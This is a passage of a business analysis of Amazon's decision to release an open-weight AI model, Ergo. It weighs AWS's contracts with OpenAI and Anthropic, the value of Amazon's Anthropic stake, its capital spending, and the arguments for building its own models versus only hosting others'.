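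Amazon reported in its first-quarter results that its chip business had an annual revenue rate above $20 billion. Trainium accounts for only part of that, since the figure also includes Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which supports AWS's servers. Trainium made up more than half of the 2.1 million AI chips Amazon had received over the previous 12 months. Amazon has promised OpenAI about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity starting in 2027, in addition to Anthropic's five.

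### The contracts, the stakes and the spending

| | Amount | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending commitment to AWS | $138 billion | July 2026 |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on AWS | $110 billion | 2 November 2026 |
| AWS's backlog (signed orders not yet delivered) | $578 billion | 30 September 2026 |
| Cash Amazon had put into Anthropic | $18 billion | 30 June 2026 |
| Amazon's valuation of its Anthropic stake | $238.7 billion | 30 September 2026 |
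| Amazon's capital spending forecast for 2026 | $220 billion | 29 October 2026 |

Anthropic's commitment is firmer than OpenAI's. It runs from May 2026 to April 2036, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The OpenAI figure comes from The Next Web, and the terms of that commitment are less clear. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's computing contracts. The two commitments total $248 billion. If the backlog includes all of that, the two companies account for 43% of the backlog.

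Amazon's $18 billion investment in Anthropic consists of $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and $10 billion in non-voting shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Another $15 billion was available to Anthropic at the end of June. Some of Amazon's money depends on milestones tied to computing capacity, but Anthropic blacked out the milestone figures, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

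The $238.7 billion valuation is far less certain than the cash. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon had valued its holding at $74.2 billion in April. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared both companies' filings and found that Anthropic's valuation of the same notes on the same day was $15.7 billion lower than Amazon's. Changes in value can also distort Amazon's profits. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* attributed about half of the first quarter's profit to a $16.8 billion paper gain on Anthropic. Amazon can't spend such a gain on data centres unless it sells some of the stake or borrows against it.

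Amazon is also an investor in OpenAI. In February 2026 it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest if certain conditions were met. The stake's current value may differ greatly from the amount promised.

The capital spending forecast has risen from $200 billion in February, and Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The forecast includes robots and satellites, but most of the money goes to AWS. Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to 30 September, and its shares fell 7% after it published the results. Amazon would need most of these data centres even if it didn't build models, because it has already promised much of the capacity to customers.

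### The case for only hosting

Bedrock's growth is good evidence that a host can do well with other companies' models. In the third-quarter results, Amazon listed 13 recent additions to Bedrock, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, and all 13 came from other companies. The 17-fold rise in tokens came in a year when Amazon had no frontier model and was retiring Premier. Bedrock might have grown even faster with a better Amazon model, but there is no way to know.

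Jassy's forecast supports this view. He expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of work within two or three years, with different ones standing out for coding, speed or cost. Most customers would use several. A host that offers all of them would do well in that market, and it would matter little whether one of them was Amazon's.

Keeping up with the best models is also very expensive. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, it would spend more than $19 billion in a year, over a quarter of AWS's annual operating profit at its third-quarter pace. Amazon probably spent much less on Ergo, and got a less capable model. It could also have rented out the chips it used for Ergo, since Jassy said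 customers were "gobbling up" new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

The further objection that Amazon would be competing with its largest customers is weak for now. Anthropic names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors in its filing. But it has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, more than it promised Amazon, although Google's Gemini is a much closer rival to Claude than Nova ever was. It has also committed $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which builds models too. Anthropic evidently needs computing power too badly to avoid suppliers that compete with it. The objection would be stronger if chips became plentiful.

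### The case for building

Amazon built Nova partly to avoid depending on partners. When Nova launched, Goldman (2024) wrote in *Amazon's new Nova models are part of its master plan* that Amazon didn't want to be "beholden" to Anthropic or anyone else. Amazon's stake in Anthropic hasn't solved that problem, because the shares carry no votes and Anthropic's rules cap Amazon's ownership at 12%. Anthropic also depends on cloud providers, whose marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. But that revenue came from several clouds, and Anthropic could put more effort into selling through Google or Microsoft if Amazon asked for too much.

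Having its own model gives Amazon more bargaining power only if customers would accept that model as a substitute. Ergo is a plausible substitute on moderately difficult work but not on the longest and hardest tasks, which customers will pay the most for.

Ergo also gives Amazon some insurance against trouble at Anthropic. Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice, while its computing bills are largely fixed. If Anthropic got into difficulty, Amazon could lose a major customer and much of the value of its stake at the same time, and it would be useful to have another model to sell. However, Anthropic warns in its filing that falling token prices could squeeze its business, and Amazon is now helping to push prices down. A 1% fall in the value of Amazon's stake would cost it $2.4 billion on paper. To bring in that much revenue, Bedrock would have to sell about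 800 trillion output tokens at Ergo's price of $3 per million.

Running costs are a more practical reason to build. Amazon uses AI heavily as well as selling it. More than 400 million customers used its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in the year to October, and interactions rose nearly sixfold. At that scale, a small saving on each request adds up, and with an in-house model Amazon pays no fee to another developer. Nolan cited Uber as a warning, because it used up its entire 2026 AI budget in four months. But free open-weight models also avoid the developer's fee, so Amazon's saving has to be large enough to cover the cost of building its own model.

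In 2024, Rohit Prasad explained that Prime Video wanted recaps of past seasons and that the advertising business needed generated videos, which Anthropic didn't offer. Amazon has since withdrawn its video generator, and the text-only Ergo meets neither need. Ergo may be useful elsewhere in the company, since Amazon tested it on work from its own businesses.

DeSantis's argument for designing chips and models together is perhaps the best reason to keep an in-house team. Amazon can show its own researchers an unfinished chip design without worrying that they also work closely with Google or Nvidia. Amazon post-trained Ergo on a mix of chips that included Trainium, Herrera reported, and this gave its engineers a demanding test. But Anthropic agreed in 2024 to train and run models on Trainium, so Amazon could already learn from an expert customer. Its chip designers might learn nearly as much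 from a small research team as from a commercial model.

Google, the obvious comparison, builds Gemini, designs its own chips and hosts Claude. CRN, which published Millward's article, reported that Google's cloud sales had grown by 103%, far faster than AWS's. This only slightly favours building a model, because Google's chief executive stressed "extraordinary demand" for its chips, and doubling sales is easier for a cloud business smaller than AWS.

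Finally, Amazon told customers there was demand for a US open-weight model, Mzekandaba reported. Bedrock already offered Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, but both come from Chinese companies, and a bank or government contractor may refuse to use them. Amazon could have hosted another US company's open-weight model, but Ergo did better at programming than all the ones Amazon tested. Ergo still won't satisfy every cautious buyer, because Werner Vogels told Nolan that people want to know what data goes into a model, and Amazon hasn't disclosed what went into Ergo.

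### How free weights can pay

A cloud company can give a model away because it sells what people need to run it. Most customers who want Ergo will rent it, and Bedrock is the easiest place for an existing AWS customer to do that. Jassy said that customers put their data and applications on AWS, run AI close to the data, and then buy more storage, networking and computing power for training and agents. Ergo can also attract business to Trainium, which runs it at speeds that few other hosts are likely to match.

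Another, longer-term argument is that a free model of reasonable quality helps make good models cheap and interchangeable. Model makers then can't charge as much, which leaves customers more to spend on running the models. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted by Goldman, thought in 2024 that Amazon was betting on AI becoming so common that "it won't, in the end, be special at all".

The weakness is that customers can run Ergo somewhere else. Suppose that a closed Ergo would have attracted one unit of use, all of it on Bedrock. Publishing the weights raises total use to *g* units, of which Bedrock keeps a share *s*. Amazon then sells more than it would have done with a closed model only if:

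*g* × *s* > 1

If other hosts and private servers take 40% of the use, *s* is 0.6 and total use has to rise by more than two thirds. If Amazon also has to cut its price by 10% to match its cheapest competitor, total use has to rise by 85% to bring in the same revenue. Other hosts already offer Ergo, so Amazon can't assume it will keep nearly all the business.

The licence gives Amazon some protection, because larger hosts need its agreement, which it could charge for or refuse. Amazon also plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to Bao Yilong's article on the October earnings call, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. A company that runs Ergo in its own data centre could then be a customer for those chips, but at present it would most likely use Nvidia's.

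A second problem is that much of Ergo's use on Bedrock may not be new business. A customer who would otherwise have rented Kimi there brings Amazon little extra money, and Moonshot, not Amazon, paid to develop Kimi. A customer who switches from an expensive closed model will probably spend less with AWS, although Amazon no longer has to share the revenue with a partner. Amazon gains most from customers who come from another cloud, who avoid Chinese models, or who can afford a new use for AI only at Ergo's price.

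### How analysts and Amazon's leaders saw re:Invent

The two analysts Herrera interviewed saw Ergo as a modest move. Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy thought Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. "They realized they had to take a step backwards to take more steps forwards," he said. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester pointed out that Amazon often makes its own version of services it already sells for others. He said Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone."

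Their readings are compatible, and Gualtieri's is consistent with the test results. Anderson's is harder to confirm because it assumes that the step backwards, presumably the loss of most of the flagship Nova range, was part of a plan. Neither analyst estimated what Ergo might earn.

Others were more enthusiastic. Jin (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, wrote for the Chinese technology site QbitAI that the release had a flavour of an American DeepSeek. The comparison fits the open weights and low price, but it fits the effect on the market less well because several strong open-weight models were already available. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, a company that helps businesses use AWS, told Millward that the release confirmed where the industry was heading. Presidio would benefit if more customers needed help adapting a model.

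Amazon's leaders presented Ergo as something for customers to build on. Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, urged people on X to "fine-tune it, modify it, and build it into your commercial products". DeSantis promised to adapt partners' models to Amazon's fastest chips, which would make little sense if Amazon wanted Ergo to replace them. In October, Jassy had said that Bedrock could become as large as EC2, a forecast based on customers using many companies' models.

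### What would count as success

Someone who thinks Amazon should only host other companies' models would hardly care how popular Ergo is. They would judge success by whether AWS grows by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy forecast, whether OpenAI and Anthropic pay what they have promised, and whether free cash flow becomes positive again. They would consider Ergo harmless if it cost little, but a mistake if it used chips that AWS could have rented out at a good profit.

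In July, The Next Web asked whether Amazon could build a frontier model that developers would choose over Claude, Gemini or GPT, which is a much harder test. Ergo would pass if customers with access to all of them on Bedrock regularly gave it difficult work. A high rank among US open-weight models wouldn't be enough, nor would many downloads, since trying a free model costs very little.

As insurance, Ergo could succeed with a much smaller share of the market. It would be worth having if it cut costs for Amazon's own businesses, helped Amazon get better terms from partners, or helped the chip team build better hardware. Outsiders might see the savings in Amazon's margins but would struggle to trace them to Ergo, and they may never learn what happened in a negotiation.

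The open-weight strategy is the easiest to test, at least for Amazon. The company would need to know how much of the world's Ergo use runs on Bedrock, and how many of the customers using Ergo there are new to AWS or have increased their total spending. Amazon didn't publish a comparable breakdown for Nova, so investors may have to judge Ergo without one.
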